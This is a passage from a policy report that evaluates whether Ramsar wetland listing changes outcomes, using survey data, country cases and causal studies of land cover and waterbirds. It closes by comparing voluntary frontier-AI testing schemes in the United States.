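The survey of governments is the broadest record of what happens after listing, but it also depends most on governments' own judgement. Only 65% of members replied for the 2025 conference, compared with 88% in 2018 and 71% in 2022. About 60% of those that replied had a national wetland policy or equivalent, down from 68% in 2022, but different groups of countries replied each time, so a change of this size may mean very little. Many governments said they lacked the capacity to enforce their rules, especially locally, and African governments raised this often.

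According to the survey, around three quarters of listed sites have an effective management plan that is being carried out. But only 29% of governments had assessed how well all their sites were managed, so for many sites "effective" is an official's opinion rather than a measurement.

About 60% of the 112 governments said the condition of their listed wetlands had not changed, 16% (about 18 governments) said it had deteriorated, and 13% said it had improved. Only five reported or confirmed a new case under Article 3.2. Part of the difference may be due to sites that already had open files, but it is also easier to tick a box about a country's wetlands in general than to name one and explain what went wrong there.

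Governments consistently describe their listed wetlands as healthier than the rest. In the reports submitted in 2021, which the Ramsar Convention analysed for its 2025 outlook, 19.5% of governments said that their listed sites were deteriorating, while 41.5% said so of their wetlands generally. The difference may arise because listing protected the sites, because governments listed wetlands that were already safe, or because officials rate places they have promised to protect more favourably. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

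The trend over time is more informative, because a constant bias by governments in favor of their own sites would not produce a trend. The share of governments reporting improvement at listed sites fell from 31.2% in 2011 to 20.3% in 2021. A separate survey of volunteers and wetland professionals, with more than 400 respondents in 2024, also found deterioration becoming more widespread since 2017. These respondents have less reason than governments to defend the list, but they choose which wetlands to report on, so the wetlands covered are not a random sample either.

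### Victoria Falls and after

Delegates at the 2025 conference urged governments with missing sheets or maps to supply them within 12 months, by the end of July 2026, but attached no consequence to missing the deadline. They asked a new working group to propose a revised information sheet by the next conference, and agreed a budget that pays for one more member of staff. According to IISD, a paragraph distinguishing sites without adequate maps from sites with old data was dropped from the final resolution after an argument about territorial disputes.

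In May 2026 the Standing Committee adopted indicators for the convention's 2025–2034 plan, according to Wetlands International's *Behind every successful wetlands COP lies a series of Standing Committees*. Better indicators will still depend on governments sending data. Rosenqvist (2026) noted, in slides for an April meeting of the international committee that coordinates Earth observation satellites, that only a fraction of members meet their reporting requirements. The Secretariat has reported on the list to every conference since 1984, so its next report is due in June 2028.

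## Country cases: how governments carried out their listing duties

The convention's records show how often governments report damage or let an information sheet lapse, but they rarely explain why one wetland recovered while another dried out. Following particular sites from the day a government listed them, through the laws, money and management that came afterwards, helps explain these differences. Such cases are good evidence of how a result came about but not of how common it is. Lawyers and journalists write mostly about wetlands that become the subject of a lawsuit or a diplomatic dispute, and little about those a government looks after for decades without one. The countries covered here, Germany, Australia, Ukraine and India, are therefore not a representative sample of the convention's members.

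### Germany: protection from a different source

Germany joined the convention in 1976 and has 35 listed sites. It designated the newest, the Rosenheim Basin Bogs, in 2021, according to *Wetland conservation under the Ramsar Convention*, a page by the federal nature agency, the Bundesamt für Naturschutz. However, Bury (2022) argues in *Zur Verknüpfung überkommener Vorstellungen völkerrechtlicher Normativität mit der unterlassenen Übernahme der Ramsar-Konvention* that the treaty has little force inside the country.

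Bury's argument concerns how international promises enter domestic law. A state that joins a treaty owes the duties to other states, but whether a German court or planning office can apply them may depend on a further legal act that brings the treaty into German law. The constitution is supposed to settle which treaties need such an act. Bury contends that the answer has also depended on how binding the responsible officials thought the treaty was at the time. Bury blames "outdated notions of normativity", meaning old-fashioned ideas about which international rules truly oblige a state. The phrase comes from the title of *Lost in Translation?* (2023), an English article on the same question. Germany never properly adopted the treaty, and people can rely on it there only to a limited extent.

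Bury sees the poor state of German wetlands as a result of this gap, noting that experts had classed about two thirds of the remaining wetlands as endangered for more than ten years. But that figure covers all German wetlands, not just the 35 on the list. The link to the legal gap is also hard to prove, because farmers and cities had drained much of the land long before 1976.

Much of the real protection for Germany's Ramsar sites comes from the European Union. The Ramsar Sites Information Service's *Annotated List of Wetlands of International Importance* describes one German site, 8,605 hectares of floodplain meadow along the Elbe, whose two parts are both Special Protection Areas under the EU's Birds Directive. That law protects wild birds and their habitats, and the companion Habitats Directive requires governments to set up protected areas for other animals and plants. Unlike Ramsar,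 the EU can enforce its rules. The European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. The Commission has sued Germany for failing to carry out the Habitats Directive.

European law also has gaps. Germany's only confirmed damage file concerns the Mühlenberger Loch, a tidal bay on the Elbe at Hamburg, where an industrial expansion took part of the site. The Secretariat opened the file in January 2001 and experts visited that September, but as of March 2025 the file had not been updated for more than six years. The Habitats Directive lets a government approve a damaging project for reasons of overriding public interest if it compensates for the loss. This resembles Ramsar's "urgent national interests" provision, except that EU law requires the government to justify its decision to others.

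### Australia: a strict law and too little water

Australia wrote the treaty into its own law. State governments there manage most land and water, but the federal parliament can legislate to carry out treaties. It has used the Ramsar Convention for this purpose twice, first in the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act of 1999. As Watson described the Act in November 2025, it makes a listed wetland a "matter of national environmental significance" and protects the wetland's ecological character, a term from the convention. Anyone who does something likely to have a significant impact on that character, directly or indirectly, commits an offence unless the federal government has approved it. Prosecutors need not prove intent to harm. A minister deciding whether to approve a project must not act inconsistently with Australia's duties under the treaty. The Act thus turned the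 soft international duty to "promote the conservation" of a site into a rule that binds farmers and developers.

The government has used this power in court. In 2003 the Secretariat opened a file on the Gwydir wetlands in New South Wales because of illegal land use. The Federal Court of Australia ruled on the clearing of listed land there in *Minister for the Environment & Heritage v Greentree (No 2)* (2004). It had to decide whether Australia had validly designated the wetland, whether state law had authorised the clearing, and whether the impact was significant. It found for the minister, and fines followed. The dispute over designation suggests that when a listing has consequences, landowners have a reason to look for mistakes in the paperwork and the government has a reason to get it right.

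The clearest success is at Moreton Bay in Queensland, which Australia listed in 1993. In November 2015 developers referred a proposed harbour development at Toondah to the federal government under the 1999 Act. Officials were still assessing the project's effects on the wetland in December 2022, and by June 2024 the government had refused permission. The listing may not have been decisive on its own, since the Act also protects migratory birds, but it gave the federal government a say over a harbour that would otherwise have been largely Queensland's responsibility.

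The same law has done much less for the Coorong, a long lagoon at the mouth of the Murray River in South Australia. Engineers had regulated the river for decades before Australia listed the site in 1985, and the river mouth had closed for the first time on record in 1981. In December 2006, during a severe drought, Australia notified the Secretariat of the site's decline. In September 2024 the state environment department still judged the Coorong at risk of losing some of the values that make it internationally important. The lagoon gets too little fresh water because of drought and many lawful withdrawals upstream. The law can stop a new harbour because new projects need permission, but irrigators don't need permission to continue as before.

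Parliament's second use of the treaty, the Water Act of 2007, addresses this problem more directly. Schweizer, Colloff and Pittock (2022) explain in *The Dammed and the Saved* that the Act's constitutional legitimacy rests largely on environmental treaties, including Ramsar. Under the Act, the government adopted a plan for the Murray–Darling Basin, the river system that ends at the Coorong. It is spending A$13 billion to return water from irrigation to rivers and wetlands. Ramsar has no penalties, but it helped provide the legal basis for one of the country's largest environmental programmes.

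The amount of water allocated to rivers and wetlands shrank as irrigators' objections grew. In 2009 the basin authority estimated that they needed 3,000 to 7,600 gigalitres a year (a gigalitre is a billion litres). The 2012 plan required a cut in consumption of 2,750 gigalitres, according to the Environmental Defenders Office, an Australian legal organisation. Governments later reduced the figure to 2,075, and managers released an average of 1,897 gigalitres a year up to 2021, less than two thirds of the lowest estimate. Droughts and worries about water supplies also contributed to these reductions. The basin was in drought for 70% of the period between 2000 and 2020, compared with 35% of the previous century.

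In 1986 Australia listed part of the Macquarie Marshes, which lie north of the Coorong in the same basin. In 2009 it reported that the vegetation was declining and that the marsh was probably changing from a semi-permanent wetland into one that holds water only occasionally. Cotton farms upstream take water from the river and store floodwater in their own dams. Schweizer and colleagues found that managers at the marshes already practise a kind of triage, deciding by rule of thumb which areas to water. The researchers consider it unrealistic to expect much more water and recommend choosing openly, by agreed criteria. Critics of triage reply that it makes the loss of some places socially acceptable.

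Watson blames divided responsibilities as well as scarcity. In South Australia, separate laws deal with planning, water offences, reserves, pollution and Aboriginal heritage, all of which affect the Coorong. The Water Act also puts "critical human water needs", which it defines broadly, ahead of every other use. Bury (2024) likewise finds in *Deficient by Design?* that Australian law does not fully integrate the convention's requirements, though it is far more explicit than Germany's.

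### Ukraine: a canal and its neighbour

The Danube Delta lies mostly in Romania, with a smaller part in Ukraine, and both countries have listed wetlands there. In the early 2000s Ukraine decided to reopen a deep-water shipping route to the Black Sea through the Bystroe arm, on its side of the delta. According to Dragomir and Florescu (2024), in *Challenges and Strategies for Implementing the Ramsar Convention*, it wanted to revive its river ports and rely less on Romania's Sulina Canal. Ramsar experts visited in October 2003, and Ramsar and UNESCO missions proposed less harmful routes. Ukraine nevertheless completed the first phase of the Bystroe route in 2004.

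Romania made more progress through the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty that requires a state to study a project's cross-border effects and consult its neighbours before deciding to build. Ukraine had told Romania about the canal in 2002 but gave an opinion on its environmental impact only in 2004, according to Kastory, in *The dispute between Romania and Ukraine*. *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* (2024), a chapter in a book edited by the lawyers Christina Voigt and Caroline Foster, describes what happened next. Romania complained in 2004 and again in 2007. A commission of three independent experts agreed unanimously that the canal was likely to do significant harm across the border. In 2008 the Espoo members declared Ukraine in breach and threatened a formal caution unless it stopped work and repealed its decision to build the second phase. Ukraine did not stop, the caution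 took effect on 31 October 2008, and full-scale work began in 2010.

At that point the procedure seemed to have failed, because a caution carries no penalty beyond embarrassment. But in December 2020 the Espoo members were still asking Ukraine to bring the canal into full compliance "without delay", according to the campaign group Environment People Law. By 2021 they could also welcome some progress, as Ukraine had adopted national rules on environmental assessment, studied the damage, drafted a plan to compensate for it and notified Romania of a redesigned project. Romania then consulted its public on the new design, and in December 2023 Ukraine declared that it had ended the original project. Romania accepted that work could continue if it met environmental rules, as Romania Insider's *Ukraine, Romania settle dispute over Bystroye channel in Danube Delta* (2023) reported.

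After almost twenty years, international pressure had changed how Ukraine planned the canal and how it assesses projects in general, but it had not stopped the canal. The Espoo procedure may have had less effect than this suggests. Russia's invasion in 2022 made the Danube ports vital to Ukraine and gave Romania strong reasons to settle, and Ukraine's hopes of joining the EU gave it another reason to adopt European assessment rules.

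A binding court judgment does not necessarily work faster. Further up the Danube, Hungary and Slovakia took a dispute over a system of dams to the International Court of Justice. In 1997 the court told them to negotiate a solution in good faith, and nearly 25 years later they were still negotiating.

The Ramsar Convention played a small part in the dispute after its early missions. The Secretariat keeps its file on the canal under Romania, because the canal could affect Romania's part of the delta. In March 2025, fifteen months after the settlement, the Secretariat was still waiting for news. Ukraine, meanwhile, had enlarged its own listed site in the delta, Kyliiske Mouth, by 37%.

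### India: many new sites and many unanswered reports

India's 40 new sites make up only about 9% of the area that governments added to the list between July 2022 and March 2025. Twelve are smaller than 100 hectares. The names of 24 include "sanctuary" or "reserve", which suggests that state governments had already set most of them aside. They may still be good choices, since a small lake can hold a large colony of birds, but they look like the easy promises that Downs and colleagues would expect a government to make first.

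India attaches legal consequences to a listing. Its Wetlands (Conservation and Management) Rules of 2017 ban encroachment, new industry, the dumping of solid waste and the discharge of untreated sewage at every Ramsar site. In 2017 the Supreme Court also ordered governments to protect more than 200,000 other wetlands that a national survey had mapped, and it asked the state High Courts to supervise the listed sites. In December 2024 it extended that supervision to the many sites India had added since. The central government helps fund restoration through a national plan for lakes and wetlands, but the states must normally pay 40% of the cost.

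India's 2017 rules seem weaker in practice than on paper. The Ramsar Convention Secretariat holds confirmed files on damage at three Indian sites and unconfirmed reports about nine more. Several of the reports describe things the rules forbid, such as illegal building at Deepor Beel in Assam and encroachment at Kolleru Lake in Andhra Pradesh. India listed Yashwant Sagar, a reservoir near Indore, in January 2022, and by February 2024 someone had reported that a housing development seemed to be spreading into it. The file on Ashtamudi in Kerala concerns a public body, the city of Kollam, dumping waste on the banks. The Secretariat has 27 unconfirmed files worldwide on which it has received no finding since 2019, and nine of them concern Indian sites.

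Most of the old reports on India predate the 2017 rules, so they are weak evidence of how well those rules work and do not show that listing has achieved nothing. Keoladeo National Park, a famous bird reserve in Rajasthan, has a different problem because a dam upstream controls its water, and a ban on building or dumping at the park does not increase the supply.

### Why governments kept or broke their promises

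| What happened | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No domestic act brought the treaty into force | Germany | People can barely rely on the treaty itself |
| Several authorities shared the wetland or its water | Coorong; Ashtamudi | No single body answered for the outcome |
| The government wanted a competing project | Mühlenberger Loch; Bystroe | The project went ahead, though Ukraine redesigned its canal |
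| The budget, in water or money, was too small | Macquarie Marshes | Managers watered some areas and let others dry |
| National law required permission first | Moreton Bay | The government refused the harbour |
| A domestic court could hear the case | Gwydir; India | Fines at Gwydir; mixed results so far in India |
| Another binding law covered the same place | German sites; Bystroe | An outside body could find a breach |
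| Outsiders paid | Danube Delta | A reserve, which the canal then threatened |

Outside money achieved less in the delta than one might hope. According to Dragomir and Florescu, a World Bank project worth US$1.5 million helped establish the biosphere reserve on the Ukrainian side. Chayes and Chayes recommend this kind of help. But while Ukraine was willing to have a reserve, it was also determined to have a canal, and a grant for wardens and research did not change its transport policy.

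Laws and courts dealt best with single projects that needed approval and had a known developer. Refusing approval was enough to protect Moreton Bay from the harbour. Reviving Macquarie Marshes would mean taking water every year from people who already use it, and no court in these cases ordered anything similar. The convention's list includes many wetlands that are slowly drying out or filling with pollution, so the mechanisms that worked may suit only some of the list's problems.

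Since 2016, China has counted wetland protection in local officials' performance evaluations, according to Sixth Tone's *How Has the Ramsar Convention Shaped China's Wetland Protection?*. A 2022 national law also requires the authorities to designate every Ramsar site as a nationally important wetland. But agencies still coordinate badly, and some developers have relied on weak or falsified environmental assessments. Tying officials' careers to good figures gives them a reason to protect wetlands, but also a reason not to check the figures closely.

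In 2013 the Secretariat opened a file on Norway's Nordre Tyrifjord, a group of wetlands near Oslo, because of plans for a main road and a railway. Norway invited an advisory mission in 2015, the file closed in 2022, and the government enlarged the site. It is unclear whether the mission's advice changed the transport plans or whether Norway would have protected the wetlands anyway. Voluntary advice at least did not prevent a good result, and Norway had the money and the will to act on it.

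Australia's government listed the Coorong, Macquarie Marshes and Moreton Bay between 1985 and 1993, when listing brought few legal duties, and parliament attached penalties in 1999. Because the listings came first, Australia avoided the shorter list that Downs and colleagues would expect penalties to produce. A legislature could likewise let companies register AI models voluntarily and attach duties to the entries later. But a developer that knew of such precedents might expect those duties and decline to register.

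## Studies that estimate what listing changed on the ground

More detail about Nordre Tyrifjord would not show whether Norway would have protected it without the Ramsar list. To estimate the effect of listing, researchers need to study many wetlands and judge how the listed ones would have fared without it, an unobserved outcome they call the counterfactual. Several teams have tried to estimate it from satellite images and decades of bird counts. On average, they find that listing or other legal protection made little detectable difference, but the averages combine places where protection seems to have helped with places where wetlands declined despite it.

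### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose a government lists some lakes, and researchers record the amount of water in them at that time as an index value of 100. Fifteen years later, the researchers measure those lakes again, along with similar unlisted lakes.

| Lakes (invented numbers) | Water before | Water after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Similar but unlisted | 100 | 85 | −15 |

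The unlisted lakes suggest that, without listing, the listed ones would have lost 15 to drought, dams and farming. They lost 10, so listing saved 5, though someone who looked only at the listed lakes might decide that it had failed. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one group's change from the other's. Ecologists call a study built this way a before–after control–intervention design.

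Comparing listed and unlisted lakes only at the end can also mislead, because of the selection effect that Downs and colleagues would expect. Suppose the government had listed its fullest lakes, which fell from 120 to 105 while the others fell from 100 to 85. The listed lakes would hold 20 more than the others at the end, but they also held 20 more at the start. Both groups lost 15, so listing had no effect.

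Difference-in-differences can also go wrong because it assumes that both groups would have changed equally without listing. A government might list remote mountain lakes that would have lost only 8 anyway, and leave out lakes beside growing cities that lose 15. Listing would then appear to have saved 7 when it had saved nothing. Researchers reduce this risk by comparing listed sites with unlisted ones that have a similar climate and land use, and by checking that the two groups changed in parallel before listing. That check cannot rule out a later threat that reaches only one group, such as a new road.

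Many figures about Ramsar sites come from listed wetlands alone. A satellite study of China, *Spatiotemporal-based automated inundation mapping of Ramsar wetlands using Google Earth Engine*, covered all 64 of the country's sites from 1991 to 2020. It found that 37 were getting wetter and 27 drier, although the trend was statistically significant at only 14 of the wetter sites and 8 of the drier ones. The study did not include unlisted wetlands for comparison, so it can't show whether listing affected either group.

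Economists at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development lender in Beijing, cite more alarming figures in a blog post, *Beyond the Label* (2026). Between 1995 and 2018, Ramsar sites lost nearly 2,000 square kilometres of permanent water and more than 10,000 of forest, while farmland inside them grew by nearly 20,000. These losses correspond to the "−10" in the first row of the table. Governments listed many of the sites partway through the period, so some of the loss probably happened before listing.

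Anyone who evaluated a registry of AI models would face the same difficulty. If the registry recorded developers' safety testing only from the day they joined, nobody could tell later whether joining had changed that testing. An evaluator would need records from before that day, and similar records from developers that never joined.

### An estimate from 1,500 listed wetlands

In a chapter of AIIB's *Where the Water Flows* (2026), the bank's economists present their own estimate, based on about 1,500 wetlands listed since 1995. They approximated each site as a circle with the area its government had reported, and measured the land cover inside it from European Space Agency maps. They combined the results into a wetland health index, which rises with water, forest and other vegetation and falls with farmland and towns. They also used a biodiversity index, available for 2001 to 2015, that compares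 the abundance of native species with levels before human impact.

The study estimated the effect of listing in two ways. The conventional method compares each site's change after listing with changes at other sites in the same years. This can mislead when sites join at different dates, because a wetland listed in 1998 may serve as the comparison for one listed in 2010. If listing helps slowly, the older site is still improving, so the benefit to the newer one looks smaller than it is. The second method, which the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna published in 2021, avoids this problem and also adjusts for some differences between sites that joined at different times.

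| Outcome | Conventional estimate | Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wetland health index | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| Water | −0.0135* | −0.021 |
| Forest | 0.0145 | 0.011 |
| Farmland | −0.002 | 0.030 |
| Biodiversity | −0.0008* | −0.0022* |

An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically different from zero at the 5% level. Neither estimate for the health index is significant. The uncertainty range around −0.009 runs from about −0.019 to just above zero, so the data fit no effect or a slight worsening better than a clear improvement. The loss of water is significant under the conventional method but not under the more robust one. Only the fall in biodiversity is clear under both methods, and it is small.

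Every wetland in the sample was eventually listed, so the economists seem to have compared newly listed sites with sites that governments had not listed yet. This helps because governments eventually thought all of these wetlands worth listing. The economists also found no sign that the sites were on different paths in the ten years before listing. But the timing of a listing may not be random. A government might list a marsh when developers take an interest in it, and the marsh would then decline for reasons unrelated to the list.

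The circles are another weakness, because a listed strip of coast or a branching river delta is not circular. The economists must have counted some land outside the boundaries and missed some wetland inside them. Such errors usually push an estimate towards zero. Land cover data also don't measure pollution or the number of birds on the water, both of which are part of a wetland's ecological character. The study is good evidence that listing did not produce large gains in water or vegetation across the world, but it cannot exclude modest gains.

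### Birds before and after protection

Bird counts measure something closer to what the convention's founders wanted to save. In *Protected areas have a mixed impact on waterbirds, but management helps*, Wauchope, Jones and colleagues (2022) used volunteer and professional counts from 68 countries to study 1,506 protected areas of many kinds, including Ramsar sites, and 27,055 waterbird populations. A population is one species at one site, such as the teal on a particular lake.

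The main analysis required counts from at least seven of the ten years before protection and seven of the ten after. The researchers paired each protected population with an unprotected one of the same species, on the same continent and within 500 kilometres, with a similar climate and similar human pressure. They discarded pairs whose numbers were already diverging before protection. They repeated the whole analysis 20 times with different choices, such as the maximum distance between paired sites, and got similar results.

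Protection helped 27% of the populations and harmed 21%. It had no detectable effect on 48%, and the statistical models failed for the remaining 4%. Most of the populations in the "no effect" group were stable, growing or newly arrived. Populations that were declining or had disappeared at protected and unprotected sites alike made up 7% of all populations.

The 27% on its own overstates the benefit. Even if protection did nothing, local differences would make some pairs of sites diverge, probably about equally often in each direction. The small gap of six percentage points between helped and harmed populations is a better guide to the average benefit.

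Wauchope and her colleagues also checked what they would have concluded from simpler comparisons. They would have put 37% of the populations in a different category if they had used only before-and-after figures, and 50% if they had only compared protected and unprotected sites after protection began. Of the populations that seemed to be harmed by protection in the second comparison, 92% turned out to be unaffected or better off. Errors of this size are a reason to distrust most of the older literature on protected areas, whether it reports good or bad effects.

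Populations did better in areas that the researchers classed as managed for waterbirds. The chance that protection helped a population was 1 to 25 percentage points higher in a large area of this kind than in a small area without such management, with an average of 9. This is some of the best statistical evidence in favour of listing, but the class combines Ramsar sites with Special Protection Areas under the EU's Birds Directive, so the result does not show what Ramsar contributes. Sites were also classed by legal label rather than by what anyone did there, so a neglected Ramsar site counts as managed and a carefully run reserve with another label does not. Wauchope and colleagues think that this mislabelling hides some of the benefit of management.

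The data have other gaps. Bird counters tend to stop visiting a place once its birds have gone, so the study could not measure whether protected areas prevented wetlands from being completely destroyed. The sample consists mostly of common species and of sites in Europe, North America and East Asia.

### Morocco and its neighbours

The most favourable study of the Ramsar list itself comes from Morocco. Kleijn, Cherkaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Waterbirds increase more rapidly in Ramsar-designated wetlands than in unprotected wetlands*, analysed 21 years of counts from more than 200 wetlands. After designation, bird numbers and species numbers grew faster at Ramsar sites than at unprotected ones. Growth at wetlands in a separate national conservation programme fell between the two.

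The Ramsar sites also had more of the open water and bare ground that most waterbirds prefer, but Kleijn and colleagues could not tell whether conservation work had created that habitat or whether it was there before. Morocco's history adds to this doubt, because the country went from 4 Ramsar sites to 24 in 2005 by drawing on wetlands that had been in a national network of protected areas since 1996. Officials had already singled out the new sites as valuable, and some of them may have been improving before they were listed.

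That history comes from *Assessing the effectiveness of the Ramsar Convention in preserving wintering waterbirds*, in which Gaget, Le Viol and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern around the whole Mediterranean. They compared winter waterbird counts between 1991 and 2012 at 251 places inside Ramsar sites and 3,486 outside them, in 24 countries. They divided the countries into four regions and the birds into strictly protected species and species that people may hunt.

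This gave eight comparisons. Listed sites did better in one, for strictly protected species in the Maghreb (Algeria, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia), where numbers rose by 19% over the period. They did worse in two, for huntable species in the Maghreb and in southern Europe. The other five showed no clear difference. One favourable result out of eight is weak evidence that listing helps, though it agrees with the earlier Moroccan study.

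Management plans, which set out how managers intend to look after a site, seem to matter in the Maghreb. Populations of strictly protected species there grew by 14% at listed sites where managers had implemented a plan and fell by 21% at those without one. In southern Europe, plans made no clear difference for strictly protected species, and huntable species did worse where a plan was in force, perhaps because managers were not trying to help common ducks. Only 43% of the Ramsar wetlands in the study had a working plan, and Gaget and colleagues had little information about what the plans required or what powers managers had to carry them out.

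The list might add nothing in southern Europe because Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected areas, overlaps 81% of the Ramsar network there and probably covers many of the unlisted wetlands as well. A study that compares a listed marsh with an unlisted one may then be comparing two marshes under the same European law. The Baie de l'Aiguillon on France's Atlantic coast, for example, has about 70,000 waterbirds each year and a national nature reserve, but France had not put it on the Ramsar list.

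### Evidence that governments choose the easier sites

The same counts show that the listed sites were much better for birds to begin with. They made up only 7% of the places surveyed around the Mediterranean but held 43% of the birds. Gaget and colleagues included only Ramsar sites that had qualified because of their birds, so simply comparing them with unlisted wetlands would make the list look very effective.

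Sites that are good for birds may also improve faster whether or not anyone protects them. The conservation group BirdLife International maps Important Bird and Biodiversity Areas, which are chosen for their importance to birds regardless of legal status. Pavón-Jordán, Abdou and colleagues (2020), in *Positive impacts of important bird and biodiversity areas on wintering waterbirds*, followed 61 species at 27,201 sites in Europe and North Africa. Numbers grew faster inside the mapped areas, whether or not those areas had legal protection. If the same places had been on the Ramsar list, its supporters might have credited the list with the growth. The result does not prove that protection is useless, because conservationists look after some of the unprotected areas informally.

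Wetlands that qualify for the Ramsar list but are not on it would make the fairest comparison group for listed sites. In *Gap analysis of the Ramsar site network at 50* (2021), Etayeb, Popoff and their colleagues identified more than 150 such wetlands around the Mediterranean that are important for wintering waterbirds. Their count is also a partial measure of the list's coverage, limited to that region and to importance for wintering waterbirds. No worldwide count exists.

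How governments choose sites matters just as much when the law is stronger than Ramsar. Grupp, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Protected Area Policies in the European Union*, studied all types of land protection in the EU and some neighbouring countries from 1985 to 2019. They divided the land into 117 million squares, each 300 metres across, and measured how green the vegetation was from satellite images and how much light there was at night, as a sign of human activity. They then used the Callaway–Sant'Anna method to compare protected land with similar unprotected land.

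Protection had almost no effect on either measure. The result held for land that governments protected early and late, up to three decades after protection, in each of the five largest EU countries, and at every level of strictness.

Grupp and colleagues trace this to how Europe chooses and regulates protected land. The EU sets targets for the total area, but national and local authorities decide which land to protect and how strictly. They apply strict rules mostly to land that is already green and has few people, where there is little activity to restrict. Such land is about 4% of the protected area. More than half of the protected area faces greater pressure from people and farming but has weak rules.

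Like the government with three wetlands in the earlier example, a local authority can win praise by protecting land that was already safe. Grupp and colleagues call the value of this praise "green glow". In their model, an authority may also refuse protection that would benefit society. In an example with invented numbers, strict protection of a farmed meadow is worth 8 to nature and costs 4 to farmers and 1 in administration, so society would gain 3. But an authority that counts only a quarter of the benefit to nature gets 2 from that and 2 from praise, which is less than the total cost of 5, so it refuses. It can still designate the meadow under rules that let farming continue unchanged, which costs 1 and wins the same praise.

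A government choosing Ramsar sites may have similar motives, but the European result does not transfer directly to wetlands. Greenness is a poor measure of a marsh's condition, because a marsh can lose its birds and stay green. The researchers also left out open water.

### Governance, income and size

The bank's economists also found that wetland health and biodiversity improved after listing in countries that ranked above the global median on the Environmental Performance Index, a general score for environmental health and policy. In countries below the median, wetland health deteriorated, mostly because of farming. Listed sites lost water in countries with weak water management, while listing had little or no effect on water where management was stronger. Listing was associated with worse results in poorer countries and neutral or occasionally better results in richer ones.

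In *Successful conservation of global waterbird populations depends on effective governance* (2018), Amano and colleagues studied changes in 461 waterbird species and found that effective government was the strongest predictor of rising numbers. According to a summary by Pavón-Jordán and colleagues, protecting more land was associated with more birds only in well-governed countries.

These comparisons show only correlations. Well-governed countries usually also differ from badly governed ones in wealth, population growth and demand for farmland, any of which could help explain the results. AIIB notes that scores on the environmental index closely follow income per person, so its groupings of countries by environmental performance and by income are largely the same and should not count as separate evidence. The environmental score also partly reflects the state of a country's nature, which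 is close to what the economists were trying to explain.

AIIB's explanation, that poorer countries lack the money and staff to enforce protection, also does not fully account for the negative estimates. A listing that nobody enforces should leave a wetland no better off, but it should not make the wetland worse. Governments in poorer countries may tend to list wetlands that are already under growing pressure, or listing may attract visitors and roads that the authorities cannot control. The estimates do not show which of these is right, if either is.

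The Mediterranean results complicate the pattern further, because the one benefit there appeared in the Maghreb and not in richer southern Europe. Listing may help only countries that have enough capacity to act on it and don't already have stronger laws with the same effect, which would reconcile the two findings. Governments in the Maghreb were writing national wetland strategies and had few other conservation tools, so a Ramsar listing could add to them. This explanation fits the evidence, but it was devised after the results were known and rests on a handful of countries.

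Studies disagree about how a site's size affects results. AIIB found better results at smaller wetlands, which are easier to monitor and have fewer competing users. Wauchope and colleagues found a weak advantage for larger protected areas. The difference may arise because AIIB measured land cover, while Wauchope and colleagues counted birds, which may need more room. Until someone measures both at the same sites, size is a poor basis for predicting where listing will work.

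### Does listing fail?

The better-designed studies suggest that Ramsar listing adds little on its own and that results depend on what the country does afterwards, so losses at listed sites do not by themselves show that the list is a failure. In the Maghreb, management plans went with better results for the birds that most need protection, and wetlands in countries with stronger institutions improved after listing. Each finding is weak on its own, but they fit with the country cases, in which Australia's law stopped a harbour at Moreton Bay while water shortages continued at the Coorong.

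The studies may also miss benefits that reach wetlands off the list. Gaget and colleagues point out that EU law on birds, habitats and water drew on Ramsar recommendations, and that some governments used Ramsar status to justify protecting a site under Natura 2000. If the convention improved the treatment of listed and unlisted wetlands alike, a comparison between them would show no effect. But nobody has measured the size of this wider influence, so it cannot simply be credited to the convention.

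International agreements seem to influence how much land governments set aside. *The Impact of International Conservation Agreements on Protected Areas* (2023) examined 169 countries between 1992 and 2015 and found that members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a separate treaty from Ramsar, protected a larger share of their land, though the difference was smaller where conservation would have cost more. The study measured how much land was designated, not its condition, and the European results show that designation can be a poor guide to condition.

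A sharper test of domestic capacity would follow the same wetlands before and after a country's laws changed. Australia could provide this test because it listed many sites years before its parliament set penalties for damaging them in 1999. If legal force matters, those sites should have begun to do better than similar unlisted wetlands only after 1999. This study would avoid comparing rich countries with poor ones, but it would still have to separate the effect of the law from that of the long drought that began at about the same time.

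## Voluntary schemes for frontier AI models: who joined and what they did

Researchers could estimate the effects of Ramsar listing because volunteers had counted birds and satellites had photographed wetlands for years before governments listed the sites. Nobody has a comparable record for AI developers. Their main joint pledges date only from 2023, and the scheme that most resembles a voluntary registry, a United States framework for testing models before release, dates from August 2026. The evidence so far mostly concerns which companies joined, what they promised, and how much they have disclosed about whether they kept those promises.

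### The US testing framework

The US Commerce Department was testing models by agreement before the framework existed. In August 2024 its National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give a new government body, the AI Safety Institute, access to major models before and after release. The department later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI has described one case in which this voluntary testing changed a product. According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the centre's staff found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and OpenAI fixed them within a working day. The company chose to publish this case, so it may not be typical.

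Officials became more concerned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Some spoke of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Officials also considered a 90-day review of each model, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 cut the review to 30 days and made it voluntary.

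*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, describes how the framework should work. Government agencies measure the cyber abilities of AI models with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", so the review may end well before the public can use it. The developer may also help to choose these partners, who get the model early partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a compulsory licence or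 permit for new models.

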